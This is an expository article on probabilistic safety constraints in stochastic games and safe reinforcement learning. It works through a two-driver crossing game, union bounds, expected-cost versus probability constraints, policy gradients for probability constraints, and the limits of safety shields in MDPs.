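# Probabilistic safety constraints in stochastic games: bounding the chance that an agent enters a danger state

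## Stochastic games, policies and danger states

A stochastic game models several agents who act at the same time, with their combined actions and chance determining what situation they face next. A probabilistic safety constraint in such a game is a cap on one agent's chance of ever reaching a situation it has to avoid. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) considers a car that has to turn left at an unsigned T-junction in Mountain View, California. At each moment the car can wait or go at one of three accelerations. It does not control the drivers on the road it is crossing and can only estimate what they will do. Waiting forever keeps the car safe but never gets it through the junction. Going carries some risk, because an oncoming driver may speed up at the wrong moment. The problem is to find which behaviours keep the chance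 of a crash below a chosen number.

### From one agent to several

The simplest model of decisions under chance is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a single agent. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. At every step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. The transition function gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′, and the reward function gives the points the agent earns for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

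An MDP treats other drivers as part of the environment. Suppose an oncoming car brakes three times in ten when the turning car edges forward. The modeller can write this into the transition function as a fixed probability of 0.3. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this view "solipsistic", since any second agent belongs to the environment and cannot change its behaviour. This is acceptable if the other driver has fixed habits, but it fails if they adapt to the turning car or have goals of their own.

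A stochastic game gives every agent its own choices. With m agents, it has these parts:

- a set of states S, shared by all the agents;
- one action set for each agent, A₁ to Aₘ;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ), which gives the probability of each next state once every agent has picked an action;
- one reward function for each agent, which may depend on the state and on everybody's actions.

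The list a₁, …, aₘ is the joint action. The agents choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's current actions. An MDP is the special case with m = 1. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) also defines it as a two-agent game in which one agent has only one action available in every state.

Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit that paper with the first general dynamic model of a game, meaning one where the situation changes during play. Shapley's version was narrower than the one above. It had two players with exactly opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance of stopping at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Hoffman and Karp (1966) dropped the stopping rule in *On Nonterminating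 Stochastic Games*. Fink extended Shapley's proof that an equilibrium exists to any number of players with any mixture of interests (*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*). Littman's paper then brought the model into artificial intelligence under its other name, the Markov game.

The mixture of interests matters for safety. Two drivers at a junction gain nothing from a crash, but each would like to go first, so they are neither opponents in Shapley's sense nor a team.

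### Policies

A policy gives an agent's action probabilities after each history, which is the sequence of states visited and actions taken so far. (Game theorists usually write "strategy" for policy and "player" for agent.) A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Whether a policy is memoryless therefore depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. For example, "go whenever the nearest car is more than 60 metres away" is memoryless if the state includes that distance. "Go if the last driver slowed down for me" depends on history unless the state also records what the last driver did.

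Policies can also be deterministic or randomised. A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty after each history, while a randomised policy may spread probability over several. Either kind can be memoryless or use memory. For example, a memoryless randomised policy might have the agent go with probability 0.3 whenever it is in a certain state.

An agent that only maximises reward in an MDP never needs to randomise, because, as Littman notes, every MDP has an optimal policy that is both memoryless and deterministic. This is no longer true when several agents choose at once. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who notices. Littman found the same thing in a simulated soccer game on a grid of 20 squares, where a defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely, and the attacker can only guarantee an opening by choosing at random between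 moving and standing still. Safety constraints give agents reasons to randomise other than winning, and the crossing game below is also easiest to describe with randomised policies.

A joint policy is a list of policies, one per agent. The agent whose safety is being analyzed is called the ego agent, a term from the autonomous driving literature. The ego agent chooses its own policy, and the other agents choose the rest.

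### Runs, horizons and the probability of danger

A run is one complete play of the game, beginning with a start state and then alternating between joint actions and the states that follow them. The horizon T is the number of steps that count. In the simulations of Isele and colleagues, each step lasted 0.2 seconds and a trial could last at most 100 steps, or 20 seconds, from when the system first determined that a safe action was possible.

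A danger state is a state the ego agent must avoid, such as a collision. It is convenient to treat it as absorbing, which means that once the game enters it, the game stays there whatever anyone does. Real collisions end, but nothing after the first one can change whether a collision ever happens, so freezing the game there loses nothing for that question. With an absorbing danger state, a run enters danger at some step up to T exactly when it is in danger at step T, so it is enough to check the state at step T.

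A stochastic game alone does not determine the probability that an agent enters a danger state. It gives the chance of each next state for each joint action, but not the chance of each joint action, which depends on the agents' joint policy. Chatterjee and colleagues write that once the start state and every agent's policy are fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary random process and every event has exactly one probability. The probability of a particular run up to the horizon is the product, over all its steps, of each agent's probability of taking its action and the probability of the transition that followed. The danger probability is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that enter a danger state.

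Adding up runs one by one soon becomes hopeless. With two agents and two actions each there are four joint actions per step, and so 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of joint actions over ten steps. For memoryless policies a backward calculation avoids the problem. Write Dₙ(s) for the probability of being in danger within n further steps, starting from state s. If s is a danger state, Dₙ(s) = 1. If it is not, then D₀(s) = 0, and for larger n

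Dₙ(s) = the average of Dₙ₋₁(s′) over the possible next states s′,

where the weight on each s′ is its probability given the agents' action probabilities in s and the transition function. Ten rounds of averaging then replace a million sequences. For policies that depend on history the same calculation works with the history in place of the state, though the number of cases grows quickly.

Each agent's danger probability depends on the joint policy. If another driver changes policy, the ego agent's danger probability can change even if the ego agent's policy stays the same. A safe policy set, which contains the ego policies whose danger probability is at most some threshold δ, is therefore well defined only under an assumption about the other agents.

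### The crossing game

In the smallest useful version of the junction, two agents arrive at the same time. Each independently chooses Go or Wait. The ego agent goes with probability p and the other agent with probability q. They collide with probability 0.2 if both go, and never otherwise. An agent that gets across gains 1, and an agent that waits or collides gains 0. The collision state is a danger state for both agents.

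| Ego agent | Other agent | Probability of this pair | Chance of collision | Ego agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | pq | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Go | Wait | p(1 − q) | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | Go | (1 − p)q | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | Wait | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0 | 0 |

Only the top row can lead to a crash, so the danger probability is 0.2pq. With a threshold of δ = 0.05, the ego agent's policy is safe when 0.2pq ≤ 0.05, or pq ≤ 0.25. If the other agent goes half the time, the ego agent may go up to half the time.

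The ego agent's expected gain is p(1 − q) + 0.8pq = p(1 − 0.2q), which increases with p for every value of q. An agent that cared only about its reward would therefore always go, so only the constraint restrains the agents in this example. If both agents ignored it, the danger probability would be 0.2, four times the threshold.

One could instead represent the crash as a penalty in the rewards. In the "traffic stop" game that *Correlated equilibrium* uses as an example, a driver who crosses alone gets 1 and both drivers get −100 if both go. A large enough reward can outweigh such a penalty. With a threshold, once the danger probability reaches δ, no amount of extra reward makes a riskier policy acceptable.

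### Ten crossings and the union bound

Now let the same two agents meet ten times. After each round without a crash they move on to the next junction, whoever got across, and a crash ends the game for good. Both use the same p and q in every round. They survive one round with probability 1 − 0.2pq and all ten with probability (1 − 0.2pq)¹⁰, so the safety requirement becomes

1 − (1 − 0.2pq)¹⁰ ≤ 0.05.

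Solving for pq gives a limit of about 0.0256, compared with 0.25 for a single crossing. If the other agent goes half the time, the ego agent may now go in only about 5% of rounds, down from 50%. If the two agents instead keep pq at the single-crossing limit of 0.25, the probability that they crash at some point in the ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

A threshold therefore means little without a stated horizon. If the agents met forever with any fixed pq above zero, they would eventually crash with probability 1, so no positive pq would satisfy any δ below 1. As a middle case, suppose that Shapley's stopping rule ends the game with probability 0.1 after each safe round, so that it would last ten rounds on average if nobody crashed. The danger probability is then c/(0.1 + 0.9c), where c = 0.2pq, and keeping it at 0.05 or less requires pq ≤ 0.0262, almost the same limit as for exactly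 ten rounds.

The union bound gives nearly the same answer more quickly. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The probability of a crash in any one round is at most 0.2pq, so the probability of a crash in ten rounds is at most 10 × 0.2pq = 2pq. Keeping 2pq at or below 0.05 requires pq ≤ 0.025, which is slightly stricter than the exact limit of 0.0256.

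The union bound is useful because it does not require events to be independent, and they often are not when agents watch each other. Suppose the ego agent tosses a fair coin in each of the ten rounds to decide whether to go. The other agent waits in the first round, and after that goes exactly when the ego agent waited the round before. In each of the last nine rounds, the chance that both go is still 0.25, and the chance of a crash is 0.05, ignoring the possibility that an earlier crash ended play. Treating those nine rounds as independent gives a danger probability of 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 0.370. This understates the true figure of about 0.384, because the number of risky rounds varies less from run to run than it would under independence. The union bound of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 still holds.

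The bound also covers events that are not spread over time, and Isele and colleagues apply it across vehicles. They limit the chance that each car strays outside the region where their system expects it, multiply that limit by the number of cars, m, and require the product to be below δ. With five cars and a 1% limit for each, the chance that at least one strays is at most 5%, even if their movements are correlated because they all brake for the same pedestrian.

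The bound gets loose when the separate chances are large or numerous. At pq = 0.25, it gives 0.5 for ten crossings, while the exact danger probability is 0.40. For thirty crossings it gives 1.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, while the exact value is about 0.79. For the small thresholds that matter in safety work, the bound is usually only slightly loose, provided the limits on the separate events are correct.

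## What it means for a policy to be safe with high probability

Isele and colleagues define safety as a property of policies. Agent i's safe set contains the policies for which the probability that agent i enters a danger state at some point in a run is less than δ. The ego agent should learn the policy in its safe set that earns the most reward, and its policy should stay in that set throughout learning.

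For a fixed start state, horizon and set of policies for the other agents, D(π) is the probability that the ego agent enters a danger state under policy π. The policy is safe with high probability if D(π) is less than δ.

Safety can't be reduced to a list of forbidden actions, because whether an action is safe can depend on the rest of the policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe a small MDP in which two policies take the same action in the same state, yet one has a safety level of 0.8 while the other ends up in a state with no exit with probability 1. They conclude that safety depends on how often an agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits. The same is true of the ten crossings. Suppose the other driver goes a quarter of the time. An ego agent that goes at the first junction and waits at the other nine has a danger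 probability of 0.05, while one that goes at all ten has a danger probability of about 0.40, so we can't call Go at the first junction safe or unsafe without knowing what the agent does at the rest.

### Strict limits, learning and the other agents

Isele and colleagues require the danger probability to be less than δ. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) defines a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if the whole run stays in the safe states with probability at least 1 − δ, so a danger probability of exactly δ is also acceptable.

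The difference usually doesn't matter, but the strict inequality can cause two problems. When δ = 0, it leaves the safe set empty, since no probability is less than zero. It can also leave the agent without a best policy. If the other driver in the single crossing goes half the time, the ego agent may go with any probability p below 0.5 but not with 0.5 itself. Its expected gain rises with p, so for every allowed policy there is a slightly better one. The weak inequality avoids both problems, so from here on the safe policy set contains every π for which D(π) is at most δ.

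(Readers who look up the sources should check what δ stands for. In Moldovan and Abbeel it is the safety level, so a strict requirement has δ near 1. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use it for statistical confidence in a bound that they estimate from sampled runs.)

The requirement about learning is demanding because a reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error, acting on many policies before it finds a good one. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their training method, which is that the average safety probability over all the policies tried is at least 1 − δ in the long run. A method that alternated between policies with danger probabilities of 0 and 0.10 would meet this standard at δ = 0.05, even though half its policies would be unsafe.

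*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Isele and colleagues ask for. Its method guarantees that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a fixed margin. The margin is the bias in the method's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit by that margin in advance. The guarantee weakens as training goes on, because its probability of failing grows in proportion to the number of updates.

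Even a policy that never leaves the safe set can cause many accidents during training, because δ limits only the chance of danger in each run. Isele and colleagues trained each of their networks on 20,000 simulated runs. At δ = 0.05, a policy right at the limit would crash in about 1,000 of them.

The definition also doesn't specify how the other agents behave. Elsewhere in the paper, Isele and colleagues assume that the other drivers follow a distribution and are not adversarial. This assumption can change which policies count as safe. In the single crossing with δ = 0.05, the ego agent may always go if the other driver goes at most a quarter of the time. If the other driver always goes, the ego agent may go only a quarter of the time.

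### Start states, and the same idea in other fields

A danger probability also depends on where the run begins. Suppose nine runs in ten begin at an empty junction, and the other begins at a busy junction, where another driver always goes. An ego agent that always goes has a danger probability of 0.2 at the busy junction and 0.02 on average. With a threshold of 0.05, its danger probability is within the limit on average but exceeds it at the busy junction.

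Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safety of Stochastic Systems*, treat these as two forms of a property that they call p-safety. They study a random process whose rules are already fixed, so there are no policies to choose between. A start state is p-safe if the process, starting there, reaches a forbidden set before leaving its working region with probability at most p. This is the strong form, and a set of start states has it only if every state in the set does. The weak form averages over a distribution of start states. (The inequality varies here too. Their abstract has "less than p", as does the abstract of Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021), in *Stochastic safety for Markov chains*, but their formal definition allows equality.)

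Control theorists usually state the requirement in terms of staying safe. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, define probabilistic safety as the probability that a system under a given policy stays in its safe set for H steps from the worst start state in a given region. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) instead defines a "maximal probabilistic safe set" with tolerance α, which contains the start states from which some policy achieves safety with probability 1 − α. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, define nearly the same set over an infinite horizon.

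These definitions all apply the same test, D ≤ δ, to pairs of a policy and a start state. The safe policy set contains the policies that pass from a given start state, and the p-safe states are the start states from which a given policy passes. In the crossing game, let the start state be the number of junctions still ahead, and suppose each driver goes half the time. The state with one junction ahead is 0.05-safe because its danger probability is exactly 0.05, but the state with two is not, because its danger probability is 0.0975. Both states, and those with more junctions ahead, are still in the maximal probabilistic safe set, because the ego agent could always wait.

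### Zero risk and per-step limits

Absolute safety is the special case δ = 0, which in the crossing game requires pq = 0. If the other driver goes even once in a thousand times, the ego agent must never go, although always going would give a danger probability of only 0.0002. Moldovan and Abbeel reject this requirement as too restrictive for most environments, where there is typically a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. Some researchers still use it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training, with planetary exploration and healthcare as applications.

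A per-step limit caps the chance of entering danger at each step, given that the run has been safe so far. If the cap is 0.001, an agent that takes the full risk at each of 1,000 steps has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of entering danger. To keep the probability for the whole run at 5%, the cap would have to be about 0.00005.

If the agent can leave danger again, a designer might instead cap the chance of being in danger at each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a constraint of this kind, which requires the expected cost to stay below a threshold at every step. Under such a cap, the chance of ever entering danger can be higher than 63%. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely runs, and each is in danger at exactly one step that no other run shares, the chance of being in danger at any given step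 never exceeds 0.001, yet every run enters danger.

### Why persistent risk is fatal over an infinite horizon

If an agent's chance of entering danger is at least ε > 0 at every step, whatever has happened so far, its probability of still being safe after n steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so a smaller ε can delay entry into danger but not prevent it. This is why two drivers who keep meeting forever are certain to crash.

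Laurenti and Lahijanian describe two possibilities over an infinite horizon. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the safety probability is the chance of reaching that region safely. Otherwise, it is zero. Their example of the second case is a system with unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, where a single large enough disturbance can always push the system out of its safe set. For such systems, a threshold below 1 makes sense only over a finite horizon.

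An agent can avoid this result if its risk per round shrinks fast enough. Suppose the risk is 0.025 in the first round and halves each round after that. These risks add up to 0.05, so by the union bound the danger probability is at most 0.05 even if play never ends.

An agent can also escape danger by reaching a safe state, but a memoryless policy then has limited control over its danger probability. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states: a start, a goal and a danger state. In the start state, the agent can stay put or make an attempt. An attempt leaves it there with probability 0.9; otherwise, it moves to danger with probability β and to the goal with probability 1 − β. An agent that makes an attempt with the same positive probability at every step will eventually leave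 the start state, and it will then land in danger with probability β. With β = 0.2, the danger probability is 0.2 whether the agent makes an attempt at every step or only with probability 0.001, so trying less often delays the danger without making it less likely.

### Expected cost counts something else

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected total cost instead of a probability. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe steps and requires the average total per run to stay within a budget. If each step in danger costs 1, the total cost of a run is the number of steps it spends there. A run that enters danger spends at least one step in it, so

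danger probability ≤ expected number of steps in danger.

Ono and colleagues used this inequality in 2015 to replace a probability constraint with a stricter constraint on an expected sum, as Wachi and colleagues describe. If the expected sum is at most 0.05, the probability of entering a danger state is also at most 0.05.

Keeping the danger probability under a limit does not keep the expected cost under the same limit. A policy with a 2% chance of spending 100 steps in danger has an expected cost of 2. It satisfies a 5% limit on the danger probability, but its expected cost is 40 times a budget of 0.05. If the designer raises the budget to 2 to admit this policy, the budget also admits a policy that spends two steps in danger on every run. Chen and colleagues object that cumulative limits in general can accept violations in all runs as long as the total stays low. Limiting the total is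 the wrong approach for a car, where even one collision is too many.

The gap comes from counting the same run more than once. If the designer assigns a penalty of 1 to the first entry into danger and none afterwards, the expected penalty is the danger probability. The 2025 paper by Omidi and colleagues removes the double counting in another way, over an infinite horizon. It makes danger absorbing and gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state. A run's long-run average reward is then 1 if it never enters danger and 0 if it does, however late, so the expected average is the probability of never entering danger.

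### Discounting and late danger

Reinforcement learning often discounts the future by multiplying the reward or safety penalty at step t by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. This expresses a preference for getting rewards soon, but it also gives less weight to danger that occurs late.

With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for entering danger, entering danger at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, to the discounted cost. A budget of 0.05 then permits a danger probability of 0.05 / 0.134, or about 37%, at that step. From step 299 onwards, even certain entry into danger fits within the budget.

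Discounting makes sense if the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, which is how Moldovan and Abbeel model it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly finds that its discounted and fixed-horizon constraints are equivalent when the horizon is drawn from a geometric distribution, which is what a constant chance of ending produces. If a trip has a 1% chance of finishing at each step, few trips reach step 200, so a crash there should count for less. But if every trip lasts 300 steps, the discounted figure understates the danger.

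With a finite horizon, the designer can compensate for discounting by shrinking the budget. Danger at any step up to T counts for at least γᵀ, so a budget of δγᵀ guarantees a danger probability of at most δ. For T = 200 and δ = 0.05, the budget is about 0.0067. But danger in the first few steps counts almost in full, so the same budget limits the probability of early danger to less than 1%. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable cumulative cost can imply the probability constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

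### Learning under a probability constraint

Chen and colleagues compare the probability constraint with a limit on the average share of steps that are safe. They number the states of a run from 0 to T, which gives T + 1 steps. If the expected share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), then the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. By the inequality above, the danger probability is then also at most δ. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, 99.995% of steps must be safe on average. The policy with a 2% chance of 100 steps in danger averages only 99.8%, so this limit excludes it even though its danger probability is below the allowed 5%.

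The cumulative limit excludes some safe policies and admits no unsafe ones, so the best reward under it can never be higher than under the probability constraint. Chen and colleagues show that the loss in reward is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the reward the agent would gain per unit of relaxation in the cumulative limit. At δ = 0 the two constraints are equivalent. The bound assumes that the agent can represent any policy.

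One reason so many researchers use cumulative costs is that the gradient of an expected sum has long been standard to compute. Many learning methods describe a policy by adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve it by small steps in the direction that helps most. To respect a constraint, these methods need its gradient, which describes how it changes with θ. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believed to be the first explicit gradient for the probability constraint.

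The derivation is short. Let G be 1 for a run that stays safe throughout and 0 for any other run. The safety probability is the sum, over all runs, of the run's probability times G. Only the run's probability depends on θ, and the derivative of any probability is that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the transition terms drop out because θ does not appear in them. This leaves

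gradient of the safety probability = average over runs of G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The agent can estimate the right-hand side from its own runs without knowing the transition function.

The single crossing can be used to check the formula, with p as the adjustable parameter. The agent goes with probability p and is then safe with probability 1 − 0.2q; it waits with probability 1 − p and is then always safe. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/p for Go and −1/(1 − p) for Wait. Multiplying this derivative by 1 if the agent stays safe and 0 otherwise, then averaging, gives (1 − 0.2q) − 1 = −0.2q, which is the derivative of the safety probability 1 − 0.2pq with respect to p. The check assumes that q stays fixed when p changes. If the other driver adapts to the agent's policy, the formula misses part of the effect of changing p.

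In this form the estimate is noisy, because every unsafe run has G = 0 and contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues (2023) replace G at each step with two factors: whether the run has been safe so far, and an estimate of the chance that it will remain so. The steps before a run becomes unsafe then still contribute to the estimate. They prove that this reduces the variance of the multipliers, but offer only an intuition that it reduces the variance of the full gradient. Their training method adds the safety probability to the reward, with a weight that rises when runs are unsafe and falls when they are safe.

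The method was tested on Lunar Lander, where a simulated craft had to keep its speed below 0.9 for the whole descent, and on two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark.

| Constraint | Lunar Lander, safety | PointGoal1, safety | PointGoal1, return | CarGoal1, safety | CarGoal1, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 80.6% | 14.79 | 79.9% | 17.65 |
| Cumulative | 89.0% | 89.4% | 5.63 | 89.4% | 7.85 |
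| Probability | 95.3% | 94.3% | 6.76 | 99.1% | 14.62 |

The probability constraint was safer than the cumulative constraint on every task. On PointGoal1, the difference in return (total reward) is small compared with the spread between runs (about ±6). On the lander, Chen and colleagues set both constraints to a level of 95%. If that level applied to the share of safe steps in the cumulative version, it was much looser than the level that implies 95% safe runs, so some shortfall in safe runs was to be expected. Their obstacle-avoidance experiment is a fairer test because they varied the weight on safety under both constraints and compared policies that were equally safe. The probability constraint gave a higher return overall there too.

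Mestres and colleagues have since shown that the same gradient follows from the likelihood-ratio method, a classical technique they trace to a 1990 paper. Their derivation covers any bounded score that depends on the whole run, including the cumulative cost and the danger probability. So the missing gradient is no longer much of a reason to prefer cumulative costs.

### When no single state is dangerous

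In every definition so far, danger is a state. Prashant and Easwaran object that some dangers only exist over time, such as a vehicle's average speed exceeding a limit over some period. Each speed along the way might be acceptable on its own, so they label whole runs and parts of runs, rather than individual states, as safe or unsafe.

The usual reply is to add memory to the state. If the state records the distance covered and the time elapsed since the start of the period, "average speed above the limit at the end of the period" is an ordinary danger state, and the definition applies unchanged. Wisniewski and Bujorianu, for example, add time to the state to turn a finite-horizon problem into an infinite-horizon one. Omidi and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work that adds a yes-or-no variable recording whether the process has already visited a state it should avoid. *Saute RL* (2022)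 adds a variable that tracks how much of the allowed cost is left, and lets the policy depend on it.

Adding past information to the state always works in principle for a finite horizon, because the state can contain the entire history. Whether it is practical depends on the danger. Tracking the average speed since the start of a trip takes only two extra numbers. A moving average over the last ten steps requires the state to hold ten speeds. With 20 possible speeds, that multiplies the number of states by 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

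## The safe policy set when there is only one agent

If there are no other agents, or if the others follow known, fixed policies, the stochastic game is an MDP. The danger probability then depends only on the ego agent's policy, so each policy is either safe or unsafe without further assumptions about other agents. Even in this easy case, the safe policy set has an awkward shape.

### The smallest achievable danger probability

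We write β(s) for the smallest danger probability that any policy can achieve from state s, with no limit on the number of steps. (This β is unrelated to the β in the earlier three-state example.) A safe policy exists exactly when β is at most δ in the start state.

In a danger state, β(s) = 1. In any other state the agent has to pick some action a, after which the game moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). From s′ the agent can do no better than β(s′), so the best it can do after choosing a is the average of β over the next states. The best it can do from s is the smallest of these averages:

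β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

A function that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side returns it unchanged. There can be several fixed points, and β is the smallest. In the earlier three-state example, the agent can stay put or make an attempt, which leaves it in the same state with probability 0.9 and puts it in danger with probability 0.02. If x is the value of the start state, the equation is x = min(x, 0.9x + 0.02), and every x from 0 to 0.2 solves it. The smallest solution, 0, is the correct value because the agent can stay put forever. The largest, 0.2, is the danger probability of an agent that keeps making attempts.

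Once β is known, choosing an action that attains the minimum in each state gives a safest policy. This policy is memoryless and deterministic. In the crossing game it always waits, so β = 0 at every junction.

### Why the usual calculation gives no certificate

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that linear programming computes β in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the MDP. In practice it is slow on large models, and most people use value iteration instead. Value iteration starts with the value 1 in danger states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, the value of s is the smallest achievable probability of danger within n steps, so T rounds give the exact answer for a fixed horizon T. Without a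 fixed horizon, the values approach β from below, so stopping early underestimates it.

Value iteration can give a value far below β if it stops too early. Suppose a machine has only one available action. At each step it carries on with probability 0.99, breaks down with probability 0.005 and finishes its job with probability 0.005. Breaking down and finishing are equally likely, so the probability β that it eventually breaks down is 0.5. After ten rounds, value iteration gives about 0.048, which would pass a threshold of 0.05. Stopping once a round changes the value by less than 0.001 doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation then ends after 162 rounds at about 0.40.

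A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on β. A candidate b that equals 1 in danger states is an upper bound if applying the right-hand side of the equation to it once raises no value. This test works because value iteration starts at or below b, and putting larger values into the equation never gives smaller ones out. If the values in one round are at most b, the values in the next round are at most the updated b, which is itself at most b. The values therefore stay at or below b in every round, and so does their limit, β. For the machine, 0.6 passes the test because 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.005 = 0.599, and 0.4 fails because it gives 0.401.

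Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a b an inductive upper bound. They compute theirs with interval iteration, one of several newer variants of value iteration with guaranteed error limits.

### The safe set is not a list of safe actions

When δ = 0, an agent may take any action whose possible next states all have β = 0, and no others. A shield, which blocks or replaces an agent's actions so that a safety requirement holds, can enforce this rule on any policy. The classical shield does so. It is safe, meaning that it makes every policy safe, and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

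*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 there are MDPs in which no shield has both properties. Its example has five states. The agent moves left or right with equal probability, then chooses between a harmless action and a risky one that always leads to danger. A policy that takes the risky action on only one side, whether left or right, has a danger probability of 0.5, so it is safe under the example's threshold of 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action on both sides has a danger probability of 1.

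Now suppose some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and an agent on the left proposes the risky action. The shield can't block it, because that would interfere with a safe policy, the one that takes the risky action on the left but not on the right. By the same argument, the shield must allow the risky action on the right. But then it also allows the policy that takes the risky action on both sides, so the shield is not safe.

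The example also works with randomised policies. Let x be the probability of taking the risk on the left and y the probability of taking it on the right. The danger probability is (x + y)/2, so the safe policies are those with x + y ≤ 1, which form a triangle. A shield sets separate limits for x and y, so the policies it allows form a rectangle. No rectangle matches the triangle, so any shield excludes some safe policies or allows some unsafe ones.

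This is impossible for a shield because it has access only to the run that is actually happening, while the danger probability also depends on what the agent would have done in runs that did not happen. A designer who can inspect the whole policy in advance can calculate D(π) and compare it with δ.

### Shields that compare an action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a simpler rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020). For each action, their shield calculates the danger probability if the agent takes that action now and plays as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if this probability, multiplied by a factor k between 0 and 1 (δ in the paper), is greater than β(s). With k = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with k = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

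The rule judges each action on the assumption that the agent will behave perfectly from then on, but nothing makes the agent do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the safety requirement with high probability. Another example from Heck and colleagues shows how. An agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two it can accept or decline a 10% risk of danger, and at the third it faces an unavoidable 10% risk. The danger probability is 0.1 if it declines both options, 0.19 if it accepts one and 0.271 if it accepts both. With a threshold of 0.2, it may accept one but not both. A ratio shield with k = 0.5 allows the first option, since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1, and then allows the second for the same reason. With k above about 0.53 it blocks both, so no value of k allows exactly one.

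The rule also fails where β = 0, because k times any positive risk is greater than zero. In the crossing game, a ratio shield with any k above 0 therefore blocks Go at every junction, however small the risk. An additive version, which blocks an action if it raises the danger probability by more than a fixed amount, avoids this but still doesn't add up the risks across junctions. If the other driver goes a quarter of the time, each crossing carries a risk of 0.05. An additive limit of 0.05 then lets the ego agent go at all ten junctions, with a total danger probability of about 0.40.

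Even without an overall guarantee, such a shield can prevent many accidents. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on the arcade game Pac-Man, where they estimated the ghosts' behavior from observation and treated it as fixed probabilities. Over 300 training games on a small map with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. The share rose from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% with three. On the largest map, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

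### What weaker guarantees can achieve

Since no shield can have both properties in full, Heck and colleagues weaken one at a time.

Their optimistic shield works on the assumption that the agent would have been as safe as possible in every run that didn't happen. It keeps a running total of incurred risk. At each step, it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raised the expected value of β, weighted by the probability of reaching that step. The agent may choose any action as long as the total stays within δ − β(start). In the three-stage example, this limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept the first option, its incurred risk is 0.045, so the shield lets it proceed.

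The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have been as dangerous as possible everywhere else. The most dangerous policy has a danger probability of 0.271, so the agent's choices must together reduce that probability by 0.071 before the shield allows an avoidable risk. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the shield replaces the toss with the safest action.

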